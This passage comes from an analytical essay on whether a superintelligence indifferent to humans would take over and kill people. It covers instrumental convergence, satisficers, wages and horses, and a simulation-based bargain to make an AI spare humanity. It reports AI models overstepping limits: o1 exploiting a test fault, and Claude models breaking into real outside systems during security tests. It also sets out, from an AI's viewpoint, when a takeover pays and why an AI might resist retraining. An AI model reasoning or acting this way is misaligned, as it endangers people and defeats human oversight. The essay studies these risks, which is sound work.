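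Thorstad also described Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. In each state it might do something like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most shuffled rewards favour going there. Developers could then make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. A clever agent would surely notice that one way of counting sheep is much like another. The number of states an option leads to would then be a poor guide to how much an agent will want it, but the argument that agents will avoid shutdown relies on that number.

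These objections seem right about predicting how trained systems will behave. Turner and Tadepalli speculated in 2022 that the result would extend to advanced AIs trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful behaviour), because different rewards would instil different goals. Thorstad replied that this extension needs its own argument. But claim one doesn't depend on the theorems, because it is about what an AI with an open-ended goal would do, while the theorems bear on how common such AIs might be.

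Thorstad's 2026 paper separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that many agents would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This example gives some reason to doubt that AIs will be indifferent to people, but no reason to expect an indifferent AI to hold back, since it would have no such scruples about them.

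### What random goals have in common

The strongest criticism of the idea that most goals favour gathering resources comes from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), which treats the desires of an imagined superintelligence, Sia, as a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow assumes that we expect every possible way the world could go to satisfy Sia equally well, that she is as likely to like any one of them more than expected as to like it less by the same amount, and that how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes another.

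Gallow proved that in any single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. If we have to guess whether she would rather seize some resources or leave them alone, the odds are even. This is because his assumptions are symmetric. For any desires that favour one option, mirror-image desires that favour the other are equally likely. Gallow also lets Sia care about her actions as well as their results. If she loves calculating digits of pi, she might dislike stopping to gather more computers.

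He did find three biases:

- If her desires follow a bell curve, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance.
- In many simple decisions she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them.
- She tends to choose options that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize today or wait for one of four others. If her liking for each is random, today's prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she usually waits.

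None of these is the same as a tendency to gather resources or stay alive. Gallow described a game in which Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Roulette offers more possible choices, so she is more likely to play it. He concluded that we need careful empirical work on which desires AIs are likely to have.

His proof is a good reason not to infer the danger from ignorance alone, but it applies less to AIs that companies train to get results. A random Sia is as likely to enjoy the act of mining as to dislike it, whereas an AI trained to finish software projects will probably care more about the finished software than about the steps it took. Energy and computers help with more of an AI's goals if those goals mostly concern results.

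Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defended part of the original idea against Gallow and Thorstad. In his framework, an option gives an agent access to a set of lotteries, each assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes. He proved that if one option offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it, but not certain to. He also proved that if the option extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

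Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of bringing about whichever of three outcomes it likes best, with the remaining 40% split equally between the other two. More computing power would raise the 60% to 70%. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another would want the computing power, and would accept a small risk to get it. Tarsney thought that all-purpose resources such as money and energy might work like this, though he called this an idealisation.

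In Tarsney's framework, extra power is worth nothing to an agent that can already bring about its favourite outcome with certainty. Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so Tarsney concluded that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thought the idea that agents tend to seek power was more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the case that matters most for claim one.

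Another objection comes from the philosopher Sharadin, who argued in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is for something to promote a goal, and that the leading accounts do not support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous. This may be a problem for claims about nearly all goals, but it matters less in a particular case, such as when more steel clearly promotes the goal of making more paperclips.

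### Goals with limits

An AI's goals might have limits of several kinds, and each kind can fail in its own way.

**Amount.** The agent that wants only 80 paperclips is harmless in the two-region example because it is certain to get them. Suppose instead that it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding with the energy in the desert, and a 99.99% chance if it also takes the energy in H. If each of the 80 paperclips is worth one point and failure is worth nothing, taking the energy in H raises its expected score by 0.072. An indifferent agent that maximises its expected score takes the energy even for this small gain, and might go on to build guards and backup factories. In practice it would stop if expanding created more risk than it removed, for instance by provoking a war, but an AI that had already taken over would face less of that risk.

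**Time.** Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. But urgency doesn't make a large task safe. Thorstad quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI has to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone alive tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The AI's goal can be completed, but it causes harm because it is rushing and doesn't care about the patients.

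An AI might care only about what happens in one place, such as a single building. It could still use resources from elsewhere to improve or protect that place. And the limit helps people only if they don't need the place themselves. Christiano noted that an AI might care about turning the Earth in particular into a datacentre.

**Effort.** Developers could try to build an AI that stops once further work would have large effects on the world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares pointed to early research on this, such as "limited optimization" and "domesticity", and thought it promising. A limit on effort could do more than a limit on amount, since it would also apply to the guards and the backup factories. But the AI would have to measure its effects correctly, including those of any AI it creates.

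So a limited goal can protect people, but only if the AI also limits how hard it tries to be sure of achieving it.

### Easygoing AIs

Some people therefore hope that developers will build superintelligences that are content to do a little and then stop. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky gave several reasons why this would not solve the problem.

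His simplest reason is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen startups would carry on. This argument is convincing for an AI that does nothing useful, but a company could make a lot of money from an AI that works hard on each task, stays within its budget and stops when it has finished. An AI that spent a customer's entire budget on making one spreadsheet slightly better would also fail commercially. So the market favours AIs that persist with difficult tasks, but that doesn't mean it favours AIs that never have enough.

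Yudkowsky replied that persistence is hard to separate from ability. Stockfish contests every pawn, and he argued that a version that let you have one or two would be no simpler to build. Training an AI to solve harder problems also trains it to notice its mistakes, go back and try another way. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, as quoted by Kraus, similarly says that a mind "being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want". Kraus doubted that AIs would come to want power over people, partly because engineers can pause training, test the model and make changes. Stockfish, though persistent, is built only to win the game and does not try to acquire a second computer. Persistence makes an open-ended goal more dangerous, but the AI must have such a goal to begin with.

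A more technical reason concerns satisficers, agents that accept any plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956. Yudkowsky argued that a satisficer could build a maximiser, an AI that always tries to do better, because a powerful maximiser would achieve a good enough result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares made the same point and therefore doubted that satisficers would be safe.

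The argument shows that a satisficer *may* build a maximiser, but gives no reason to expect that outcome. If running an existing factory is also good enough, the outcome depends on which plan the satisficer thinks of first. Thousands of ordinary plans may be good enough for an easy task, but if a task is so hard that only extraordinary plans would work, building a maximiser might be one of the few that do. A small risk can also add up. If a satisficer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of building a maximiser each time it chose a plan, it would have a 63% chance of building at least one over a thousand independent choices, assuming nobody corrected it. A satisficer that also avoided creating other agents would be safer, if it kept this rule as it revised its own goals.

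Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would keep its goals unchanged. Gallow found some tendency to do so in many simple cases. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that being good at choosing means to one's ends does not require keeping the same ends. If this is right, an AI with limited goals might acquire open-ended ones without any mistake in its reasoning. But an AI could lose an open-ended goal in the same way, so the argument makes both kinds of AI harder to predict.

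Yudkowsky's other technical reason is about numbers. He thinks it takes extra machinery to limit a goal in space, time and effort, so an unlimited goal is simpler. If training gives an AI a hundred uncontrolled goals, he expects that at least one of them will be open-ended. Suppose each goal has the same chance of being open-ended, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the hundred is open-ended would then be:

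- 99.4% if each has a 5% chance;
- 63% if each has a 1% chance;
- 9.5% if each has a 0.1% chance.

So the argument is strong unless open-ended goals are very rare. Its weakest assumption is that the goals are independent, because the same training shapes them all. If that training taught an AI to finish tasks and stop, the habit might limit most of its goals. Having many goals could also help people, since one of the hundred might be a concern for humans. Yudkowsky would answer that nearly any goal about the wider world can be open-ended, but very few goals would protect people. That answer assumes that even a small concern for humans is hard to instil, which needs its own defence.

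He also warned against judging ambition by how someone behaves without power. A friend may seem to have no wish to rule the universe, but he has never had the chance. The same applies to AIs, since one that has only been given small tasks hasn't shown what it would do with the resources of a star.

Another reason to expect open-ended goals in the AIs that matter most for claim one is that an AI satisfied with a few computers has little to gain from a takeover. AIs that do take over are therefore more likely than other AIs to have wanted a great deal. They might still have wanted something limited, such as safety from being shut down or retrained, but we can't assume that their goals are as modest as those of a typical AI in use before the takeover.

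### One open-ended AI among many

Yudkowsky observed that some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. If developers built ten superintelligences and each independently had a 20% chance of having an open-ended goal, the chance that at least one had such a goal would be 89%.

An AI with open-ended goals could outgrow the others even if it started small. Suppose it controls 1% of the world's industry and doubles its number of factories and power plants every year, while the other AIs are content to stay the same size. After seven years it would have more industry than all of them together.

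AIs with limited goals would have a reason to stop one that kept expanding, because even an AI that needs only a few billion watts would lose them if its neighbour took everything. They might therefore agree to restrain any AI that grew too fast, and in the early years they would have much more industry than it did. Yudkowsky's comparison with billionaires leaves out this kind of restraint, which governments and competitors also impose on billionaires.

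But AIs indifferent to people would restrain an open-ended AI for their own sake. They might stop it from taking their power plants but let it take the wheat fields that feed people. They might also expand in self-defence, and would then use up land and energy much as an open-ended AI would. So a mostly modest population of AIs would reliably protect people only if some of the AIs enforcing the limits wanted people to keep what they need, or if the limits happened to protect those things.

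### What present systems do

Thorstad describes a small experiment in which researchers trained an agent to harvest trees where trees were plentiful. It learned to chop them down as fast as possible, and when the researchers moved it somewhere new, it destroyed the forest. The agent was too simple to understand that it would run out of trees, so this is not a clear case of an AI having a goal that no amount of resources would satisfy. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as AIs learn from a wider range of situations.

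More capable models have shown a different problem. Yudkowsky's main example was o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, an early version had to retrieve hidden text from a practice system, which failed to start because of a fault in the test software. The model found another fault, used it to start the practice system and obtained the text. OpenAI reported that its infrastructure had remained secure. The test showed that a model would look for an unexpected way round an obstacle, but it harmed nobody, and o1 is now long out of date.

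The incidents of 2026 were more serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned, concluding that they had discounted evidence that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempts at concealment.

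These incidents support Yudkowsky's view that training AIs to solve difficult problems can make them persist even when doing so harms other people. They also weaken one of Thorstad's arguments, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still act carelessly towards other people while working on a task. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave good moral reasons. He took this as evidence that language models understand that they should not pursue such a goal without regard for the harm they cause.

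This is still far from taking resources without limit. The Claude models were working on finite tasks that people had given them. They were reckless in how they pursued those tasks, but that is not evidence that they wanted more computers or money for their own purposes. The false description of their surroundings also makes it harder to tell how they would treat people they knew to be real. A model that finished its task and kept gathering resources without being asked would be better evidence of an open-ended goal.

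A reckless AI with a limited goal could still do great harm if the task were large enough and the AI had enough power, as in Russell's story about cancer. Current models do not try to take over the world's energy supply, but this is only weak evidence about their goals, because none of them has been in a position to succeed.

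## Look for selfish reasons to keep people alive

An indifferent AI would have a reason to keep people alive if they were worth more to it than the resources they use. Farmers keep cows for this reason, whether or not they are fond of them. If the same held for humans, claim one would be false, because an AI could spare us without caring about us at all.

### Comparative advantage

People who hope an AI would have selfish reasons to keep humans alive often cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his essay for MIRI about the Sun, Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

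| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is larger in buns. In the six hours it takes to make 10 hot dogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns, so it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog. Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Both countries therefore gain if Freedonia trades buns for Sylvania's hot dogs at any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. The trade saves Freedonia one hour of work and Sylvania five.

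A superintelligence could gain from trading with people in the same way. If it were a million times better than us at physics but only a thousand times better at laying bricks, it could leave the bricklaying to us and spend more of its time on physics.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example compares trading with not trading, but Freedonia could also invade. Suppose taking Sylvania's land would save Freedonia four hours of work, even after subtracting the work spent on the war. Trade saves it only one hour, so a selfish Freedonia invades. Yudkowsky cites the European conquest of the Americas, where comparative advantage did not guarantee that Europeans would profit more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land.

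The example also assumes that Sylvania's workers will survive no matter how little they earn. Real workers need food, and growing food takes land and sunlight that an AI could use for something else.

The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. If an AI covered that area with solar panels that converted a fifth of the sunlight, it would get about 68,000 watts. If a robot that works as well as a person uses 500 watts, the panels could run 136 robots, or 68 if half the energy went into building and repairing them. A person would then have to produce more than 68 robots do to be worth the land that feeds them.

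The AI could feed people more efficiently than farms do. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so a factory that turned a tenth of its electricity into food could feed someone with 1,000 watts. But the same power could run two robots, which don't sleep. Even if the person had a comparative advantage in some task, they would still use more resources than they produced.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about selling Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault might value a biscuit at more than $77, but he won't pay you that much if a shop sells them for less.

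A standard economic model gives the same result for wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* starts from the equation

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ,

where *Y* is total output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories, and *W* is land. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If AIs that can do any human job multiply both labour and capital by *n*, while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of *n*⁻ᶜ. Suppose *c* is 0.1. A thousandfold expansion would then halve the wage, and a millionfold expansion would cut it to a quarter.

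When all the workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because starvation eventually makes labour scarce. If AIs can replace the workers, wages could fall to the cost of running an AI, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person. Better technology would push wages up, and Epoch AI thinks this could outweigh the other effects for many years, but physics limits how far technology can improve. The essay's guess is a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

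Those guesses are about wages. The essay does not predict that people would starve, since they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. But after a takeover by an indifferent AI, people would keep their savings only if the AI had some reason to let them.

The price of mental work is already falling fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If this continued, a task that costs $100 in computing today would cost about five cents in three years. The paper also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of leading models at once. Physical work will probably keep its value longer, because replacing it takes robots.

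### Horses

*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, it compares people to horses after the invention of the car.

The United States had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915, according to Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*. By 1960 it had 3.1 million, a fall of 88%. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before, but each grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, as Olmstead and Rhode (2001) explain in *Reshaping the Landscape*. Feeding American horses and mules took 93 million acres in 1915 but only 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. The change came faster in towns and mines, where the number of horses fell from 3.45 million in 1910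 to 380,000 in 1925.

Yudkowsky's remark that owners sent horses to glue factories is close to the truth. According to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, the number of horses slaughtered for animal food from 1948 to 1958 averaged about 40% of the fall in the number on farms. Most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

The comparison has limits. The fall took 45 years, because tractors improved gradually and farmers kept some horses for odd jobs. Csorba found that about a third of farms still used horses or mules for at least a day in 1956, but two-thirds of those farms used them for less than ten days. Odd jobs can keep some animals in work without justifying the cost of feeding 26 million.

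Unlike horses, people can also negotiate, go on strike and own land. This might protect them in a market economy where AIs obey the law, but it would protect them much less after a takeover, when the AIs would decide who owned what. American horse numbers had recovered to an estimated 9.2 million by 2003, but mainly because people enjoy having horses, and an indifferent AI would not enjoy having people around.

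Cows seem to be a better precedent, since farmers keep them in huge numbers for profit. Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that we keep cows because we don't know how to turn their parts into something more useful. If laboratories could grow good meat cheaply, he expects the number of cows might collapse too. He thinks an AI would similarly stop trading with people once it could use their atoms to make a better trading partner.

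### Ants

Another common comparison is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argued in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that people misunderstand this example. Ants could do plenty of work worth trading for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks or chasing other insects off crops. We can't force them to do it, since we can only kill them or take their crumbs.

She estimated what it might cost to hire an ant colony to clean a floor. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, and she guessed that $5 would be enough to draw them away from foraging. A colony can strip about 70 grams of meat a day from a carcass, which is more than the weight of crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants could therefore clean that floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

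Grace concluded that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. Even a simple deal would help both sides. For example, we could give the ants a plate of honey in the garden if they all left the house. An AI could talk to us, so people would not be useless to it merely because they were weak. Grace granted that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AIs will probably be able to do everything humans can at some point. But she argued that AIs could become powerful before then.

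This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the strong never trade with the weak, but it doesn't show that the weak could compete on price. If a machine could clean the cafeteria for $1, nobody would hire the ants, even if they understood the offer perfectly. The ants could also agree to leave the house only if there were a garden that nobody else wanted. Similarly, people's offer to get out of an AI's way would be worth something to it only while they could obstruct it, and would save them only if they had somewhere left to go.

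People might also be useful as objects of study. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman mentioned their value to science among the weak reasons an AI might have to spare them. For instance, an AI might want to know how evolved species tend to behave before it meets others. But it could learn most of this from a small population or from detailed records, and it would need neither once it had learned enough.

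### While the AI still needs people

An AI that killed everyone today would destroy itself, because its computers would soon lose power without people to run the power stations. Mines and chip factories also need human workers. This is the strongest selfish reason to keep people alive, but it would disappear once machines could do these jobs.

Humanoid robot production gives a rough idea of how long that might take. Suppose production grows from about 16,000 robots in 2025, the AI needs 10 million to run everything it depends on, and the robots are good enough to replace people and don't wear out. The AI would have enough in 2034 if production doubles every year, or in 2030 if it quadruples. If it needed a billion robots instead, the dates would be 2040 and 2033. A hundredfold increase in the number needed therefore delays the date by only three to six years. The quality of the robots may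 matter more, because clumsy robots couldn't run a chip factory however many there were.

Dependence would not protect everyone, either. The AI would need electricians, miners and engineers, and the people who feed and care for them. It would have no selfish reason to feed people who could not work, unless the workers insisted. They might well insist, since they could credibly threaten to cut production while the AI needs what they produce, as in the economic model described earlier.

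A patient AI could also avoid the problem by waiting. Companies already want to build robots, so it could let people pay for the machines that will replace them, and take over afterwards. Its dependence on people would delay the takeover and give them more time to notice the danger, but it would not help them survive once the takeover began. An AI that feared losing to a rival or being retrained might not be able to wait that long. If it couldn't wait, it would have to keep many people alive for a while after taking control.

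### People as a threat

Soares thinks an AI would also have a selfish reason to kill people. A species that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be able to challenge the first. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that killing people would be easier than protecting everything the AI builds from whatever they might create. The AI could watch everyone closely instead, he says, but people would try to evade the surveillance, so why "leave clever antagonists at your rear"?

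Shulman replied in the comments that guarding people would take far less than a trillionth of an advanced AI society's resources, even if it assigned several superintelligent guards to each person and had them run the person's home and local machinery as well. He thought this would not take much energy compared with what the human body uses.

A rough calculation supports him, at least for an AI that has expanded into space. Suppose guarding each of 8 billion people takes 1,000 watts. The total is 8 trillion watts, which is about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output but 40% of all the energy humanity uses today. A weak AI still on Earth might find methods that use less energy, such as seizing the factories that make advanced chips, but it could also make mistakes. Christiano similarly thought that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that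 the threat from people would hardly matter to a very powerful one.

So people are most dangerous to an AI in the early years, when it also needs their work most. It might respond by killing those who could build a rival and keeping the rest at work. Later it would have little to fear from people and little need for their work. But Shulman's reply doesn't give a fully indifferent AI any reason to post guards, however few resources they take. It shows that guarding against the threat would add very little to the resources needed to spare people, which matters if the AI has some reason to spare them.

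### An offer from another branch of history

An AI could have a selfish reason to leave people alone, even if they had nothing to offer it, if some distant civilisation would reward AIs for sparing the species that built them. The idea goes back at least to 2007, and Matolcsi (2024) worked out a detailed version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

It relies on there being other humans, or similar creatures, who succeed in building an AI that shares their values. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches that are all equally real. Humanity might lose control of AI in our branch but keep it in others. The people in a lucky branch could eventually control the resources of many galaxies, and Matolcsi proposes that they do the following:

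1. They run many simulations of civilisations that are about to build very capable AI. The simulations are so realistic that a young AI inside one can't tell that its world is simulated. If computers can't manage this, they use real planets with fake stars in the sky.
2. When an AI seizes power inside a simulation, they watch what it does.
3. The AI passes the test if it prevents other dangerous AIs, otherwise leaves people alone, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
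4. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe. One that fails gets, at best, a server to run on.

Now suppose that an AI takes over the real Earth. It can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to being in one. If it spares people, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one planet, the Earth, if it isn't. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare people if

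10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which is true whenever *p* is more than one in eleven.

Suppose people keep control in one branch out of ten and lose it in the other nine. If the people in the branch where they keep control run nine simulations, there are as many simulated takeovers as real ones, so an AI that has just taken over should set *p* at one half. By sparing people, it would gain four and a half planets on average.

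Matolcsi stresses that this is a trade, despite the joke in his title about bamboozling the AI. In the example, people in the lucky branch give up 90 planets to save nine Earths. Someone who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible might think this a bad trade. Matolcsi would make it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

Nothing can pass between our branch and the branch of the people offering the reward, so they never meet the AI they are trying to influence. The AI spares humans because it predicts that someone would reward it, and the people offering the reward do so because they predict that AIs will respond this way. This is acausal trade, or cooperation between parties who only predict each other. Matolcsi thinks that acausal trade and his scheme are basically the same, but that people make fewer mistakes when they think in terms of simulations.

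He also proposed reducing the ten-planet reward in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give it two planets if it let only some population live on in freedom, or if it killed everyone but ran uploads (digital copies of their brains) in a virtual world. He would add up to ten more for improvements to the Earth that people then and now would approve of. To earn the reward, the AI would need to predict what would please the people running the simulation, which doesn't require a perfect theory of human values. Training would already have given it practice at predicting what people reward.

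An offer of ten planets might be too small. Matolcsi estimated that if sparing people delayed the AI's expansion into space by a year, the AI could lose up to a hundred-millionth of the resources it could ever reach, which is far more than ten planets. He would then offer more, and he thinks enough people would be willing to give up that much.

An AI that mainly wanted to survive might accept a more demanding bargain. The simulators could guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared the Earth, and give it at most a 25% chance if it did neither. Such an AI has little use for one more planet, so it would give up almost nothing by cooperating.

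### Whether anyone could and would pay

Among several objections in the comments under Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that the number of simulations was irrelevant to an AI that cares about the world outside its own experience. He thought such an AI would consider only how much other civilisations would offer and how much it would have to give up. Matolcsi mostly agreed, but wanted to run the simulations anyway, because the first AI to take over might not reason in such a sophisticated way.

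Soares doubted that the survivors would have enough resources to do it. Suppose that people in one branch are about to lose control, and that 75 quantum events, each with even odds, would all have to go the right way to save them. Only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², would then survive. Even if the survivors gave away everything they had, they could hardly buy a single star for each branch that lost. Our uncertainty about the outcome doesn't imply that more branches survive. A person might reasonably give humanity a 20% chance, but this could reflect not knowing whether nearly all branches fail or nearly all succeed.

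Matolcsi found odds like these hard to believe, because many accidents could affect the outcome. A war over Taiwan might halt chip production, for example, or a key researcher might fall ill. He also argued that if the result were so settled, one person's work on AI safety could hardly change it, and Soares would do more good by fighting malaria. Soares answered that his figure applied to people who branched off shortly before the end. With 50 years to go, he thought 75 lucky events would very likely be enough, since they would change who was born. But survivors from a branch that split off so early would have a vast number of doomed civilisations to rescue, and less reason to feel that ours was their own.

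Other species might be able to compensate AIs for keeping people alive. One commenter guessed that species produced by evolution control about half of all resources, and thought that even with a thousandth, they could persuade AIs not to kill everyone while giving up little. The successful species could treat this as a kind of insurance, since none would have known in advance which would fail. Soares replied that each species would have to contribute a lot to such insurance, because many would fail for the same reasons.

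It is also unclear whether survivors would want to keep such a promise, since a promise made today can't bind people who will be safe and enormously rich in a million years. Another commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books, which he ignores as an adult. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth on toys. This is plausible for people as they are now, who would barely notice the loss. But the commenter pointed out that people who can always turn more resources into more of what they value would notice it more.

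Other bidders might offer the AI a better deal. Soares imagined an AI in another branch that wants staples and offers to make paperclips there if our AI makes staples here. One reader added that an AI could run its own simulations to cancel out the ones humans run. Matolcsi thought both would struggle to outbid humans, because some humans would give up many planets to save one particular planet, which an AI that valued all planets equally would never do.

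An AI might ignore even a generous offer. Soares argued that an AI that cared only about its own experiences would see the scheme as a threat to punish it in simulations, and that a sensible agent refuses to give in to threats. Matolcsi hoped to avoid this by making sure that every simulated AI would be glad to have existed. He also admitted that some AIs might dismiss the idea, as many shrewd politicians would. Others might see no point in guessing what their simulators wanted, because so many different beings could be simulating them. An AI in a hurry might still kill billions of people to secure its takeover, since losing the few planets offered as a reward would matter less to it than losing the war.

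### Whether the AI could tell that it is real

The most technical objection was that the AI could work out which kind of world it was in. Soares compared history to a gas that starts squeezed into the corner of a box and spreads until it looks completely mixed. Only a tiny fraction of the arrangements that look mixed could have come from that corner. Someone who knows only the temperature and pressure could easily invent a plausible arrangement, but it would almost never be one that could have started in the corner.

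Similarly, Soares argued, future simulators could invent plausible civilisations, but few of them would exist in any real branch. Suppose that for every civilisation that really arises, 2⁵⁰ others look just as plausible to the simulators. The simulators would then need to run about 10¹⁵ simulations to have a good chance of including ours. Soares thought the true number of alternatives might be as high as 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which would require more simulations than they could run. An AI on the real Earth could then conclude that a world like its own was far more likely to be real than simulated, and ignore the offer.

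Matolcsi replied that the AI would be just as ignorant as the simulators. It would see a planet with a certain gravity and two-eyed inhabitants, but it couldn't calculate whether those details had ever arisen in a real branch, so it couldn't use them to judge whether its world was simulated. The simulators could also avoid inventing civilisations by hiding near a planet where life had evolved naturally, waiting until its inhabitants were about to build a dangerous AI, and using that AI for the test.

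The two of them planned to settle the matter with a bet, judged by a panel. While they were working out the terms, Soares changed his mind and wrote that his argument about simulators being unable to pick out sufficiently real AIs was "straightforwardly incorrect". Another commenter still defended it, arguing that a simulated world takes more information to describe than a real one, because you have to describe the real universe and then locate the simulation inside it. Matolcsi's example of the hidden observers seems to answer this, since an AI on a watched planet is in the same physical universe as everyone else.

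His reply removes one reason for the AI to ignore the offer, but it doesn't show that anyone has made such an offer. Whether anyone has depends on how many civilisations keep control of their AIs and what they then choose to do, and nobody has good evidence about either.

### Selling people to aliens

Even after this concession, Soares thought the scheme could be simpler. In the original scheme, aliens hiding near a planet would give two stars to an AI that had given one star to its makers. They could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers the second star to live on. Everyone would end up with the same resources as in the original scheme, and nobody would have to fake anything.

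An AI that expected to meet such buyers could scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans in storage. This needs no other branches of history, and no agreement between parties who never meet. It needs only aliens within reach who would pay for the scans, and an AI that thinks of this before it is too late. Soares had already called it plausible in 2023, in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*

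He didn't find this very comforting. Some aliens might buy people out of kindness. Others might do so because they had agreed to help species like ours, and he accepted that this group might not be negligible. But still others might want human minds for their own purposes, so he expected the results to be strange more often than good. Matolcsi still wanted future humans to run some simulations, because an AI might discover that no friendly aliens were within its reach.

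The two plans also differ in what happens to the Earth. In Matolcsi's scheme, the AI earns its full reward only if it leaves living people on a habitable planet. Scans need no farmland or sunlight, so an AI that planned to sell them to aliens could still use up the Earth, killing everyone on it before any aliens arrived.

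## Work out what sparing people would cost the AI

A reward from aliens, or from people in another branch of history, would be a fairly weak reason for an AI to spare humanity, and so would caring about people slightly. An AI would act on such a reason only if it had to give up little to do so. How much it would have to give up matters only if it has some such reason to spare people.

The resources an AI would give up to spare people can be compared with two totals. The first is the Sun's output, which is most of what the AI could use in its early centuries. The second is all the matter and energy it could ever reach, which is vastly greater and mostly in other galaxies.

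### The Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled as far as the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of radius *d* = 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres. The Earth, with radius *R* = 6.37 × 10⁶ metres, blocks a disc of area π*R*². Its share of the light is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky uses the same figure. On the website If Anyone Builds It, the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares correctly give the share as one part in 2.2 billion, but they also write it as 0.0000045 percent, which is a hundred times too high. The right percentage is 0.000000045.

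An AI that spread to other galaxies would have much more energy available. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) estimated that a civilisation filling every galaxy it could still reach would have about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of starlight. The Earth receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or about 4 parts in 10³⁰ of that total. Ord's figure assumes travel at nearly the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, the AI could reach only a thousandth as much starlight, but the Earth's share would still be negligible.

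### Leaving a gap in the swarm

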